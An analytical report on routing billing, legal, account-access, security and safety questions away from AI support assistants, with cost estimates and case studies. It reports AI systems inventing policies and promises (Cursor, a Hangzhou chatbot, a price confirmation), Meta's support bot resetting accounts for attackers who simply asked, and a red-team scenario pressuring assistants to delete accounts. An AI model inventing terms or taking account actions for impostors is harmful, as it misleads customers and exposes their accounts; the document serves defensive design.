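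In January 2026, China's Hangzhou Internet Court refused to enforce a chatbot's promise to pay a user 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The chatbot had invented a university campus and made the offer when the user objected. He sued the developer for 9,999 yuan. The court held that AI lacks legal capacity and so cannot make "legally recognized expressions of intent", City News Service reported. Neither side appealed, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. The reasoning sounds broad, but the case concerned a general AI application, not a company's own support channel, where an offer of money is far more believable.

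English law is no clearer on this point. According to CMS's *UKJT consultation*, the taskforce left contract formation out of its consultation draft. Until courts give more guidance, a firm cannot know which of its assistant's promises it will have to keep.

### Cursor's invented policy

A false statement about terms can cost a company money even if nobody sues. In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding tool made by Anysphere, found that switching between devices logged them out. One of them wrote to customer support, and an AI assistant replied in an email signed "Sam". It invented a policy, saying that Cursor worked with one device per subscription "as a core security feature", as quoted by eWeek.

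The user posted about the exchange on Reddit and Hacker News, where many of the software developers who use Cursor would see it. Many programmers work on more than one computer, so the supposed rule would have made the product much less useful to them. Some customers announced they were cancelling. Anysphere corrected the error about three hours later, according to CX Network's *Chatbot hallucination at Anysphere sparks customer backlash and subscription cancellations*. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, also reports cancellations. Neither gives the number of cancellations, so the cost of the error is unknown.

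Anysphere co-founder Michael Truell wrote on Reddit that no such policy existed and that customers could use several machines. He added that the company had recently changed how it secured login sessions and was investigating whether this had caused the problem. Fanatical Futurist (2025) quotes later comments in which Truell confirmed that the change had caused the problem for some users. He also said that the company had refunded the user who complained and now labelled AI replies in email support. Anysphere kept AI as the first filter for those emails, so it chose to disclose its use of AI rather than adopt human-only routing.

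A label urging the customer to be careful would not have corrected the answer. Sorting questions by topic would also have failed here, because "Why do I keep getting logged out?" is a technical question, and a router looking for billing or legal language would have let the assistant answer it. What the subscription includes came up only in the assistant's reply. A firm that doesn't want its assistant to state contract terms therefore has to check draft replies for them as well as incoming messages. It could also send login questions to human agents for a few days after changing its login system. The agents might not know the cause either, but they can say so and ask the engineers.

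### Messages that start a legal process

A legal commentary on Mondaq lists customer messages that may have legal effect, including "I dispute this transaction" and "I revoke authorization". An assistant can answer such a message politely and correctly but still leave the firm at risk by not passing it to the department that has to act. A firm that measures only wrong answers would miss this failure.

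Under Regulation E, a US rule on electronic transfers, a customer can report an error orally or in writing, provided the notice identifies the customer and the account and gives a reason for believing there was an error. The bank may ask for written confirmation within 10 business days, but a valid oral notice starts the process. Before launching an assistant, a bank should determine whether a chat message counts as notice, which depends on the message's content, the channel and what the bank has told customers about reporting errors.

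Under Regulation Z, a formal notice of a billing error generally has to be in writing. It must reach the creditor's designated address for such notices within 60 days of the first statement showing the error. A chat message may therefore not count, and a reassuring reply could lead the customer to miss the deadline. Suppose the creditor sends the statement on 1 March. On 20 April, the customer complains in the chat window and the assistant replies that it has opened a dispute, so the customer sees no need to write a letter. By the time an employee reads the conversation on 5 May, the 30 April deadline has passed.

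In June 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, listed failure to recognise disputes among the recurring risks of chatbots. The bureau said its paper imposed no obligations, but the Mondaq article sensibly suggests using the failures described in that paper as test cases. Firms outside finance can adapt these tests, since a cancellation, a request for a copy of personal data or a formal complaint may also start a deadline, depending on the law that applies and how the customer sends it.

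For these messages, the router should tolerate many false alarms. If having a person handle a message costs the example firm $8 and a missed notice costs $2,000, the firm should pass on any message with more than a 0.4% chance of being a notice ($8 ÷ $2,000), assuming the person recognises it. This rule will also send staff many customers who are only grumbling. While customers wait, the assistant can confirm when their message arrived and state which address or form the procedure requires. It should not say that the firm has opened a dispute or accepted a cancellation unless that has happened.

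### Where to draw the line within each topic

The most important distinction in billing and legal questions is whether the assistant repeats something the firm has already published or commits the firm to something new. Five messages to the example firm illustrate the difficulties.

If a customer asks, "What does the team plan cost?", the assistant adds little legal risk by repeating the website's price exactly, especially if it reads the price from the same record as the checkout page. The firm is already responsible for the price on its website, and Rivers treated a static page and a chatbot alike. "Will I keep my old price if I add a colleague today?" is harder, because the assistant has to apply a general rule to one account and can quote the rule correctly but still apply it wrongly.

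When a customer asks "Why did you charge me $84 this month?", the assistant can read out the invoice if it lists seven users at $12 each. A person should answer if the record shows two payments and no reason for the second, because an assistant may invent one, as Cursor's did. According to the Mondaq article, a general warning about mistakes may count for less when an assistant works inside a customer's account and gives specific, unqualified answers there.

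When a customer asks "Can I have my money back?", the assistant can explain the published policy and collect the date and amount of the payment. A person, or a fixed rule that checks the payment records, should decide whether to give the refund. The assistant should also word its explanation carefully, because a customer would probably take "you should receive a refund" as a promise, even if the firm meant it to describe the policy.

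**"Does clause 9 let us leave early if you raise the price?"** The assistant can quote the clause. Explaining what it means for this customer is legal interpretation, which an ordinary support agent should not attempt either, so the router should send the question to someone who handles contracts. DLA Piper notes that recent American cases include allegations that chatbot answers amounted to practising law without authorisation.

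**"Our lawyer will file a claim on Friday."** The assistant should acknowledge the message, not comment on the dispute, and pass everything to a named person in the legal department. The firm may also have a duty to preserve the conversation as evidence. Some of these threats will be bluffs, but neither an assistant nor a support agent is well placed to judge which. Having people read all of the firm's legal, security and safety messages would cost only about $1,600 a month in staff time, not counting lawyers' time.

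The first two examples could start as human-only and move to the assistant once it passes a test on past questions. Notices of legal action would still need a response from a person even if the assistant became more accurate, so human handling of them is better treated as a permanent policy than as an interim control.

### How well assistants resolve billing disputes

The most specific public figures come from a survey of 497 customers between December 2022 and February 2023, when few companies are likely to have had support assistants built on current kinds of language model. Gartner (2023), a research and advisory company, found in that survey that customers who used a chatbot at some stage resolved 17% of billing disputes, compared with 58% of returns and cancellations. New York City's consumer agency has cited both numbers.

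The 17% is the share of billing disputes that customers reported as resolved, so chatbots did not necessarily give wrong answers in the other 83%. Some chatbots may have had no access to the account. Gartner's announcement does not give the number of billing disputes behind the figure, which could be small, or a rate for customers who dealt only with people. The large gap between the rates for returns and billing disputes is more informative. A return usually follows a fixed procedure, while a dispute requires someone to establish what happened and decide who is right.

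Customers were only 2% more likely to use a chatbot for a return or cancellation than for a billing dispute, so a firm cannot rely on them to take disputes to a person unprompted.

Newer surveys do not appear to give a separate rate for billing. Gartner (2024) surveyed 5,728 customers in December 2023 and found that self-service of all kinds fully resolved 14% of issues, and only 36% of those that customers called "very simple". Self-service includes help pages and account menus as well as chatbots, so these results cannot update the 17%. Gartner (2026) reported in July that customers' use of company chatbots had not changed significantly since 2022, while their use of outside AI tools for service problems had nearly doubled in a year, but these findings do not measure how often the tools resolved the problem. Assistants may now resolve many more disputes than they did in 2023, but a firm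 would need its own results to know.

### The case for automating routine billing answers

The assistant should still handle some billing questions. A customer who needs a copy of an invoice at midnight gains nothing by waiting for an agent, who would only look up the same document. Such requests make up most of the example firm's billing conversations, and sending them to agents would add cost and delay without reducing errors.

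People can also miss a customer's mistake. Moffatt spoke to an Air Canada employee on the day of the first booking, and the call did not clear up the misunderstanding. An assistant that reads prices and invoice lines from the firm's records may be more consistent than a busy agent working from memory.

Keeping the assistant silent may also send customers to outside AI tools. If they already use these tools for service problems, some will ask them about prices and refund rules. An outside tool may rely on an old copy of the firm's website and has no access to the customer's account. The firm's own assistant can at least use the current price list, and the firm can correct the assistant's mistakes.

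The strongest practical objection is that routine questions do not always stay routine. A request for an invoice may turn into "I never ordered this", and the router then has to move the conversation to a person at once. If it doesn't, the experience can also discourage customers from using the assistant for simpler requests. Gartner (2026) reported in September that only 27% of customers would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. A customer who has argued with an assistant over a double charge may phone an agent for the next invoice, so sending disputes to people early also protects the savings from automating routine requests.

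## Account access, security and safety questions

Mistakes about account access, security and safety tend to cause harm quickly, and the harm is hard to undo. A firm can correct most billing mistakes with a refund, but it can do little once a stranger has read a customer's private messages or a battery the customer kept using has caught fire. Someone asking about access or security may also be an attacker who wants the assistant to make a mistake.

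Attackers can make an assistant's past accuracy a poor guide to whether it will meet the escalation threshold. Suppose that 2 of the example firm's 600 monthly access conversations come from people trying to get into somebody else's account, and that each success costs the firm $2,000. An assistant that accepted everyone's claim to own an account would act correctly in 598 of the 600 cases, or 99.7%, just above the 99.6% threshold for errors of that size. If word spreads and 200 attackers write the next month, alongside 598 genuine customers, accuracy falls to 75% and the firm loses $400,000, even though the assistant hasn't changed. The firm can't foresee this by sampling past conversations, so it also has to test how the assistant handles access requests by attacking its own system.

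### Meta's High Touch Support

Meta turned to AI for account recovery after years of complaints about its support. Some users had found small claims court a more reliable way to get help, according to Engadget's *Meta says it's fixing its broken support system*. In *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), Meta conceded that its support had not always met expectations. It also claimed that AI had helped raise the success rate for recovering hacked accounts in the US and Canada by more than 30% that year. Meta did not give the underlying rates, so this relative increase could mean a rise from 20% to 26% or from 60% to 78%.

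In March 2026 Meta launched an assistant that could answer questions and reset passwords, typically responding in under five seconds. Meta (2026) said it had begun offering the assistant to people who could not log in, starting with selected cases in the US and Canada.

High Touch Support was one of Meta's recovery tools for Instagram. Meta explained what went wrong with it in letters to state attorneys general, who receive reports of data breaches in the United States. The letter to Nebraska, *Incident Notification* (2026), describes a missing check. A password reset is normally safe because the link goes to an email address already on the account. People using High Touch Support could supply an address and ask for a link. The system should have refused any address that did not match the account, but a bug caused it to send the link anyway. Whoever received it could choose a new password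 and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) give 17 April as the date of the breach and 31 May as the date Meta discovered it, 44 days later. They list 20,225 people as affected. This is a maximum, because Meta counted every account that lacked two-factor authentication, had a reset through the tool and was probably accessed by an intruder, and the real owners may have requested some of those resets. The intruders could have seen private messages, dates of birth, phone numbers and linked services, but Meta said it did not know what, if anything, they had looked at.

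On 31 May, Meta disabled the tool and cancelled every outstanding reset link issued through the faulty path. It also locked the affected accounts behind a security check and told their owners to reset their passwords. It promised to repair the email check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery processes on its other platforms. The Maine listing gives 19 June as the date of the formal notice to users, although Instagram had begun warning some of them in the first days of June.

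*In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) reports, based on internal documents, that the attack affected about 34,000 accounts. Intruders breached 20,000 of them and changed the user names of more than 3,500. Short user names sell for large sums, which probably explains much of the attackers' interest.

### Where the accounts of the attack differ

Several reports, including Whittaker's (2026) *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* and The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts*, give the number of victims as "at least" 20,225. The Decoder also notes that Meta calls the figure an upper bound. That description fits Meta's counting method better than "at least" does.

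The starting date is less certain. According to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers*, people had been discussing the weakness on Telegram since March. Isaac and Tan say hackers discovered it in May. Meta's date of 17 April may be when the first misuse it could find in its records occurred.

Meta's letter implies that the danger ended on 31 May, and its spokesman Andy Stone said on 1 June that the company had fixed the problem. The next day, more users reported losing their accounts, and people on Telegram claimed that the method still worked, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* relays a claim that Meta had only removed a button and left the underlying function running. Some of these users may have been late to notice an earlier theft,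 or mistaken Meta's own security messages for a new attack. But Jane Manchun Wong, a well-known app researcher, said that after the announcement she lost one account and had another's password changed. The public evidence does not settle whether the method still worked after Meta announced the fix.

Two-factor authentication probably blocked this attack, though reports conflict. Meta says that only accounts without it were taken over, and Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the hackers who published a video of the method said it failed on accounts with a second factor. They were boasting about the attack, so they had little reason to understate what it could do. Wong said her lost account had two-factor authentication switched on, and Engadget cites security researchers who believed it gave no protection. She may have lost her account in another way.

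The sharpest disagreement is about whether the AI was at fault. Meta wrote that the tool "functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in separate code. Cybersecurity experts quoted in Inside Retail's *How the Sephora Instagram hack exposed Meta's AI weakness* blamed companies for giving so much authority over accounts to AI systems that can be manipulated. Willison (2026), a software developer, thought the attack hardly counted as manipulating the model, since the attackers had simply asked. Meta had connected its support bot to a function that could take over an account in one step.

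Meta's explanation and Willison's are compatible. A working check would have stopped the attack even if the model was easy to fool, and making the model harder to fool would not have supplied the missing check. The model was therefore not the main fault, but Meta was still responsible for letting an assistant start password resets for strangers without making sure that the check behind it worked.

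### Whether the tool came back

SecurityWeek reported in June that Meta would restore the tool only after fixing the vulnerability. As of early October 2026, Meta does not appear to have announced a relaunch or said that it has abandoned the tool.

Two later pages mention similar help, but neither shows that the recovery tool has returned. Meta's *Customer support* still advertised password resets later in June, but it describes the general assistant on Facebook and Instagram. In September, the Swedish outlet Dagens PS wrote in *Hackare fick Metas egen AI att lämna ut Instagramkonton* that Meta would extend the login help to more countries, but Meta had promised this in March, before the attack became public.

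The shutdown was also narrower than the letters suggest. The internal documents record a decision to "leave all products on" and pause one experiment, a password chat on Instagram. There is a reasonable case for this, because other recovery tools help people who are locked out, and switching them all off would have left many of them locked out while stopping no known attack. But Meta had only just begun to check whether those tools had the same weakness. A company in this position can keep the tools on but stop them from sending anything to a new address until the review is finished.

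### Whether people are harder to deceive

The Next Web asserts that a human support agent would have verified the caller's identity before changing an account. If that is true, it supports human-only routing for access questions. But the same article lists bribing telecom employees among the older ways of stealing valuable user names, and Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, said attackers can also talk human support staff into giving away access.

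The best-known example is the lawsuit that Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, filed in July 2025 against Cognizant, the company that ran its IT help desk. Clorox alleges that an attacker phoned the desk in August 2023, claimed to be an employee, and got agents to issue new passwords and reset two-factor authentication without checking who was calling. Clorox says it had given Cognizant a procedure for verifying callers, and puts its losses at about $380 million. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, not to manage its cybersecurity. If the allegations are accurate, the agents had a way to verify the caller but did not use it.

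A cyberattack on the British retailer Marks and Spencer in April 2025 stopped its online orders for about six weeks. The company expected the attack to reduce that year's operating profit by around £300 million. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee in July 2025 that the attackers had got in by impersonating somebody and that a third party was involved. Press reports said they had tricked an outsourced help desk into resetting credentials, though Norman did not fully describe the method to MPs.

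Both cases concern employees' logins, which open far more than one customer's account, so the losses are a poor guide to what a customer-support mistake would cost. The cases do show that having a person take the call does not guarantee that the caller's identity is checked. An agent who wants to help, and whose manager measures how quickly calls end, has reasons to believe a plausible caller. There appear to be no published figures comparing how often human agents and AI assistants give impostors access to accounts.

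Slowness is one advantage people have over software. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) points out that software can repeat a mistake day and night. An agent at the example firm who spends fifteen minutes on each conversation could give away at most 32 accounts in an eight-hour day, whereas the breaches in Meta's filing average about 460 a day. A firm can get part of this advantage with software by capping resets per hour and alerting someone when requests rise unusually fast.

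### What verification has to do, whoever answers

Suppose a customer of the example firm writes, "I've changed jobs and can't get into my old email. Please send the reset link to this address instead." This may well be true, but an attacker would write the same thing, and neither an assistant nor a human agent can tell from the wording whether the request is genuine.

The safest rule is to send reset links only to an address or phone number that was on the account before the conversation began. The assistant can then send them without judging whether the customer is honest. Adding a new address is riskier, so the customer should have to prove ownership another way, such as through a device that is still logged in or, for business software, confirmation from a second administrator at the same company. The firm should also write to the old address and wait, perhaps for two days, so that the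 real owner can object.

The proof has to be something an attacker cannot easily collect or imitate. A familiar location is weak evidence because anybody can use software to make a connection appear to come from another place, as the Instagram attackers reportedly did. Video can also be unreliable. According to Malwarebytes' *Meta's AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026), attackers who faced an additional identity check apparently passed it with fake videos made from the victims' Instagram pictures. Dates of birth, job titles and managers' names are often public.

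Whoever handles the request must not be able to skip the check. If Clorox's account is right, a written procedure did not stop human agents from skipping it. An instruction to a language model is no stronger, so code should enforce the check for both the agent and the assistant. A password reset should also leave two-factor authentication in place, so that one successful lie does not defeat both protections.

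Strict checks shut out some honest customers. Somebody who has lost their phone and their old mailbox may have no accepted proof left. A human agent can help by examining an invoice, calling the customer's company on its published number or asking a colleague for a second opinion. Suppose 60 of the firm's 600 monthly access conversations are like this and each takes half an hour. At $32 an hour, they cost $960 a month. The other 540 could go to the assistant once the firm has tried and failed to break the check.

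Without a route to a person, a customer can be stuck indefinitely. Victims of the Instagram attack said they could not pass their problem to a human, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. In September 2026 a Toronto woman, Jasmine Ault, said that Meta had closed her accounts without warning and that she could reach only AI chatbots, according to Karadeglija's *Toronto woman says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (2026). She said she had lost 20 years of memories. Meta had not responded when the story appeared, so it gives only her side. In March the company had promised that people would keep a key role in appeals against disabled accounts.

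### Tessa and the eating disorder helpline

Most people who ask safety questions are sincere, so the main danger is bad advice or a late answer. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, faced both dangers in 2023. It had decided to close its telephone and chat helpline at the start of June. A few employees and about 200 volunteers staffed the helpline. NEDA planned to keep offering Tessa, a chatbot that taught people ways to improve their body image.

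Tessa had better evidence behind it than most chatbots. Its developers had tested it in a randomised trial with 700 women at risk of an eating disorder, and those who used it became less preoccupied with their weight and shape. The tested version gave replies the researchers had written in advance. Cass, the company that ran the software, later added a feature that answered questions with generative AI.

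In late May Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder, published screenshots in which Tessa gave her weight-loss advice, including to count calories and weigh herself regularly. Such advice can be ordinary for other people but is dangerous for people with eating disorders. NEDA took the chatbot down on 30 May, two days before the helpline was due to close.

The trial had shown that one version was safe enough for the women who took part, but that result did not cover replies that a different system composed later. A firm that lifts a restriction because an assistant has passed a test should therefore restore the restriction when the supplier changes the model or adds a feature, and keep it until someone repeats the test. NEDA also made the mistake of closing its human helpline while it was relying more on software, so it had no helpline of its own to send people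 to when it switched Tessa off.

### When waiting for a person is the danger

People also tell general-purpose assistants about suicidal thoughts. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The share is surely lower in software support, but customers who write about debt, a failed business or a dead relative's account may be in serious distress.

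Assistants handle clear cases of suicide risk better than uncertain ones. McBain and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. None directly answered any question that clinicians had rated very high risk, but they did not respond in ways that reliably distinguished between intermediate levels of risk. Newer models may do better. The study also tested single questions, whereas a support customer's distress may emerge gradually over a conversation about something else.

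Lawmakers have concentrated on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts and refer the user to crisis services. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators to have a similar procedure and publish it. As enacted, both laws exempt assistants that a business uses only for customer service. The example firm would therefore have no duty under either law, though a customer in danger needs the same help whichever kind of chatbot they are using.

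Suppose a customer writes at 2 a.m. on a Saturday to cancel his subscription, and says that his business has failed and he does not want to live. Under ordinary human-only routing, he would be told that a colleague will take over, and then hear nothing until Monday. The rule protects customers from wrong answers, but here it would endanger the customer by delaying help.

The firm should make an exception to the rule and have the assistant reply at once with a fixed message, written beforehand by the firm with advice from clinicians. The message should tell the customer to call the emergency services if he is in immediate danger and give a crisis line for his country, such as 988 in the United States. The model should not compose this message or try to counsel the customer. Meanwhile, the system should alert an employee on call, if there is one, and stop the cancellation from triggering cheerful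 offers to stay.

An ordinary support agent is not a crisis counsellor, so the immediate goal is to connect the customer with one. The agent's job is to respond kindly, deal with the cancellation and follow the firm's emergency procedure. The firm also needs to check its crisis line numbers regularly, because an out-of-date one would be worse than most errors in its help pages.

As with notices of legal action, the firm should accept many false alarms when detecting customers in crisis. A customer who writes "this spreadsheet is killing me" and receives a crisis number may be puzzled or annoyed but is hardly harmed, whereas a customer in real danger may die if the system misses the message. Even the assistant in *Helping Customers in Distress* may miss nearly one in ten of the cases that need a handoff. The firm can help customers the system misses by always showing emergency contacts in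 the chat window.

The same approach works for dangerous products. If a customer reports a burning smell from a charger, the assistant should immediately repeat the manufacturer's approved instructions for making it safe and pass the report to a person, without first asking diagnostic questions. It should not suggest that the product is safe to use again, because someone with the authority to assess the fault has to decide that.

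### Three kinds of security message

The assistant can answer general security questions, such as "Do you offer two-factor authentication?", from the published help page, and a quick answer may prevent an attack. Sending these questions to people would add delay for little benefit. Questions about the firm's own defences that the published pages do not answer, such as which software protects its servers, are better sent to a person, because whoever is asking may be looking for a way in.

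A customer who writes "Somebody has logged into my account from another country" is reporting a possible breach. A person should take over, but the assistant can first take safe, reversible steps, such as offering to log out every device and freeze changes to the account. An attacker could request a freeze to inconvenience the owner, so the firm should make it easy for the verified owner to undo, but the assistant should not be able to lift it. The assistant should not tell the customer that no data has leaked, because it cannot know.

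If a customer writes "I can see another company's invoices in my account", the breach may affect many customers, and the firm needs its security team at once. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation generally gives an organisation 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A report left in a support queue over a weekend could use up most of that time, and the firm may have to argue about when it became aware of the breach.

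Vulnerability reports describe a weakness that somebody could exploit, whether or not anybody has. They often come from independent researchers who are not customers, so a router that requires an account number may turn them away. The assistant should give the firm's published security contact, pass on the full message unchanged and confirm that it has done so. It should not dispute the finding or promise a reward. It also should not ask the researcher to try again, because the researcher could take that as permission to probe customers' data.

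Many such reports will be mistaken, and some will be attempts to sell unnecessary services, but the firm's security staff can reject those quickly. They cost more per hour than support agents but would see only part of the firm's 200 legal, security and safety conversations a month. People on Telegram were reportedly discussing the Instagram weakness in March, more than two months before Meta says it found the problem. One clear report to the right engineer could have shortened that gap considerably.

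## How the routing is enforced

A firm that sends refund disputes to people must first recognise them. Software does this in layers, from the buttons a customer sees before typing to the message saying that a person will reply. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the example firm sends all 2,000 of its high-risk conversations to people and leaves the 8,000 routine ones to the assistant.

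### Menus and page context

The firm can learn something about a question's topic before the customer types it. It can put a billing button above the chat box, treat any chat that starts on the payments page as a billing question, and send every reply to a price-change email to the billing team. These decisions don't use a language model, so the wording of a message cannot change them.

Menus miss customers who press the wrong button or choose "something else", and page context misses those who open the chat from an unrelated page. *Helping Customers in Distress* suggests that a few questions sort customers better than a menu. NatWest, the British bank that built the assistant, uses it to label each customer's report as fraud, scam, dispute or inconclusive.

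The developers tested it on about 3,000 cases, with a language model playing each customer from the transcript of a real phone call. The best version was 30.6% more accurate than the bank's existing telephone menu. When the bank's specialists played the customers, the gain was 16%. The developers don't give the accuracy behind either figure, so readers can't tell how many customers would still reach the wrong team.

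### Keyword rules

A keyword rule sends a message to a person if it contains a listed word or pattern, such as "refund", "lawyer" or "hacked". These rules cost almost nothing to run and always give the same result for the same message. But they catch only text that literally matches their patterns, as Mazza and Levi (2026) point out in *SCOPE*. A rule for "refund" misses "you took the money twice". It also diverts "How do I record a refund I gave my own customer?", which may be a routine question about the firm's software.

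Keyword rules therefore suit words that rarely appear in harmless messages and are risky to miss, such as "chargeback" or "subpoena". They also fail in languages that nobody wrote patterns for. NatWest's assistant blocks messages that are not in English. A firm with customers abroad could instead send them to a person.

Some customers learn which words will get them to a person. KIRO 7, a television station in Seattle, advises viewers who want a human agent to threaten to cancel, raise a billing dispute or use "power words" about money and the law. If many customers follow this advice, the billing queue will fill with unrelated questions. An obvious button for reaching a person would remove most of the reason to use these tactics.

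### A trained classifier and its errors

A topic classifier is a model trained on past messages that staff have labelled. It scores each new message for each topic, and the firm sets the score above which a message goes to a person. It can recognise "you took the money twice" as a billing complaint without a rule for that phrase. It is weakest on messages unlike its training examples, such as complaints about a price plan that started last week.

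According to Mazza and Levi, small classifiers match far larger models on a single narrow rule but become less accurate when a policy combines several conditions. This is a reason to ask a separate yes-or-no question for each high-risk topic rather than have one model apply the whole policy.

Suppose a router that combines menus, keywords and a classifier catches 97% of the 2,000 high-risk conversations each month and wrongly diverts 5% of the 8,000 routine ones. It sends people 1,940 high-risk conversations and 400 routine ones, and lets 60 high-risk ones through to the assistant. The assistant could have handled about one in six of the 2,340 conversations that people receive. At $8 each, the extra 400 cost $3,200 a month.

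The firm can lower the classifier's cut-off score to catch more high-risk messages, but it will then divert more routine ones.

| Router setting | High-risk missed | Routine diverted | Total for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 97%, wrongly diverts 5% | 60 | 400 | 2,340 |
| Catches 99%, wrongly diverts 10% | 20 | 800 | 2,780 |

The more cautious setting sends another 440 conversations to people and catches 40 more high-risk ones. This costs $3,520, or $88 for each one caught. If the assistant gets 10% of high-risk questions wrong, missing a billing question costs $20 on average and missing a legal question costs $200. If the trade-off is similar for every topic, the cautious setting is worth paying for on legal questions but not on billing ones, so the firm should set a separate cut-off for each topic.

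### Why an instruction is weaker than a missing permission

The 60 conversations that the router misses reach an assistant whose prompt may include the instruction "Never answer billing questions. Transfer them to an agent." Such an instruction is often the easiest control to add. It can catch questions that the router misclassified, because the model receives the whole conversation.

An instruction in a prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will transfer a question to a person. A language model receives the firm's instructions, the customer's messages and any retrieved pages together as text, and generates a reply based on all of it. Its training gives the firm's instructions extra weight, but nothing outside the model enforces them. The model can fail to transfer a question when the customer is insistent or the question is ambiguous. If the instruction is to transfer only when unsure,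 it can also fail because the model estimates its own accuracy poorly.

A missing permission blocks the assistant because another system enforces the restriction. If the assistant's login to the payment system does not allow refunds, the payment system rejects a refund request whatever the model writes. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, describes such permission checks as moving control "from fragile text prompts to enforceable interfaces".

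*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, 2026) compared using hints in tool descriptions to restrain models with limiting which tools they could access. In one scenario, a user first got ordinary support, then claimed that a manager had verbally approved deleting some accounts and demanded that the assistant do it at once. The researchers ran this scenario ten times on each of six models. They counted a response as safe if the model deleted nothing and either refused or escalated. When the models could see every tool and had only the hints to restrain them, they responded safely in 58.3% of the runs. When the session gave access only to basic support tools, they responded safely every time.

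The researchers work for Skilder, which sells the access system, and they tested a simulated version of it. However, a rival design with a separate agent for each department also scored 100% once a rule blocked access to the administrator agent, up from 95% without the rule. This suggests the restriction matters more than the product that applies it.

Prompts work better when customers are not trying to manipulate the assistant, but they still sometimes fail. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) gave three models an airline's policy in the prompt and ran 24 requests that the policy required them to refuse, four times each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled 96% of the requests correctly in all four runs, while GPT 5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 75%. Newer models may follow instructions more reliably.

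A barrier can fail because its code has a bug or the facts it relies on are wrong. Meta's password-reset tool had a check on email addresses, but a bug made it useless. The firm should test each barrier by attempting the forbidden action directly, without going through the assistant. Barriers are also more dependable when they use the firm's own records than when they rely on what customers say. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes both kinds. Its rules for a retailer track the state of each order, while its rules for an airline depend on the reason a customer gives for cancelling, which the software can misread or the customer can invent.

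### What removing tools and documents does not stop

Without a tool for issuing refunds, an assistant can't refund a customer, but it can still write "I've refunded you". Taking away a tool may make false claims like this more likely if the customer keeps asking and the assistant has no other way to help.

Removing policy documents has a similar limit, because the assistant may still answer without them. If the example firm deletes its refund page from the assistant's store, the model may still produce a plausible refund policy, since it was trained on many other companies' policies. The assistant may also draw on old announcements and help articles that mention refunds. The firm should therefore remove documents only if it also has a rule that sends a question to a person whenever the search finds no approved source. Human agents should keep access to the page, since they now answer these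 questions.

Removing documents also makes the assistant worse on the 60 conversations that the router misses. For billing, it may be safer to leave the current price list in the store and remove only pages that require judgement, such as the rules on exceptions.

### Checking the draft

Checking the drafted answer can catch a risky reply to a question that looked routine. The check might hold any draft that mentions a refund, interprets the contract or claims that the assistant has done something. Ordinary code can check claimed actions against the action log, which is more reliable than asking a second model whether the claim sounds true.

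The check needs a trustworthy source to compare the draft with. *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in 2026 the toilet paper company Who Gives A Crap emailed a customer that a subscription would rise from $66 for 48 rolls to $69.50 for 24. The 24 was a typo for 48, but the company's AI assistant confirmed it when the customer queried it. Checking the assistant's reply against the price list would have caught the error, but checking it against the email would not. If a rule had sent customReplies to price-change emails to staff, a person could have spotted the typo.

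NatWest's developers tested their output check on customer messages they had paired with good and bad replies. The check identified invented content with more than 95% accuracy. If a check at the example firm were wrong 5% of the time on the 7,660 conversations that reach the assistant each month, it would make about 380 mistakes. Nearly all would be good answers held back, because nearly all the conversations are routine.

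A check can also run just before an action. In *PolicyGuard*, a second model reads the whole conversation and the policy before any change to a booking, then approves the change or blocks it and names the missing step. With this check, all three assistants handled all 24 must-refuse requests correctly in all four runs, which is a clear improvement, though the test was small.

Kang and colleagues compared this with fixed code that received only the details of the proposed change. The code also helped the models refuse, but it blocked legitimate changes, cutting the number of valid requests that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed in all four runs from 13 of 26 to 5. Without the customer's side of the conversation, the second model could not determine whether the customer had confirmed a change, and none of the 104 runs that required a change succeeded.

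In that design, a blocked assistant can try again. On a human-only topic, the block should instead hand the question to a person, because a second attempt might produce a draft that is just as wrong but passes the check.

### What a second layer adds

A draft check that catches 90% of the high-risk conversations it sees would catch 54 of the 60 that the router misses each month. This assumes that the check's errors are independent of the router's, so the conversations the router missed are no harder for the check to catch than any others. The remaining 6 a month would get past both (2,000 × 3% × 10%).

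The errors are often not independent, because a message that is hard for one layer tends to be hard for the next. Suppose 40 of the 60 are in Portuguese, which neither layer handles. The check catches 90% of the other 20, so 42 conversations get through instead of 6. If the firm tested the check alone on all 2,000 high-risk conversations, the check would still catch 88% of them, so the test would hardly reveal the problem. To learn what a second layer adds, the firm has to test it on messages the first layer missed.

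Layers tend to fail together if they use the same model, learned from the same labelled examples or see only the customer's latest message. An attacker can also write a message that gets past both layers. In *PolicyGuard*, each assistant improved when it was given a checker that used the same model, so a second layer can help even when the model is shared. The checker's job was narrower, which probably helped. But the test did not measure how often an assistant and its checker made the same mistake.

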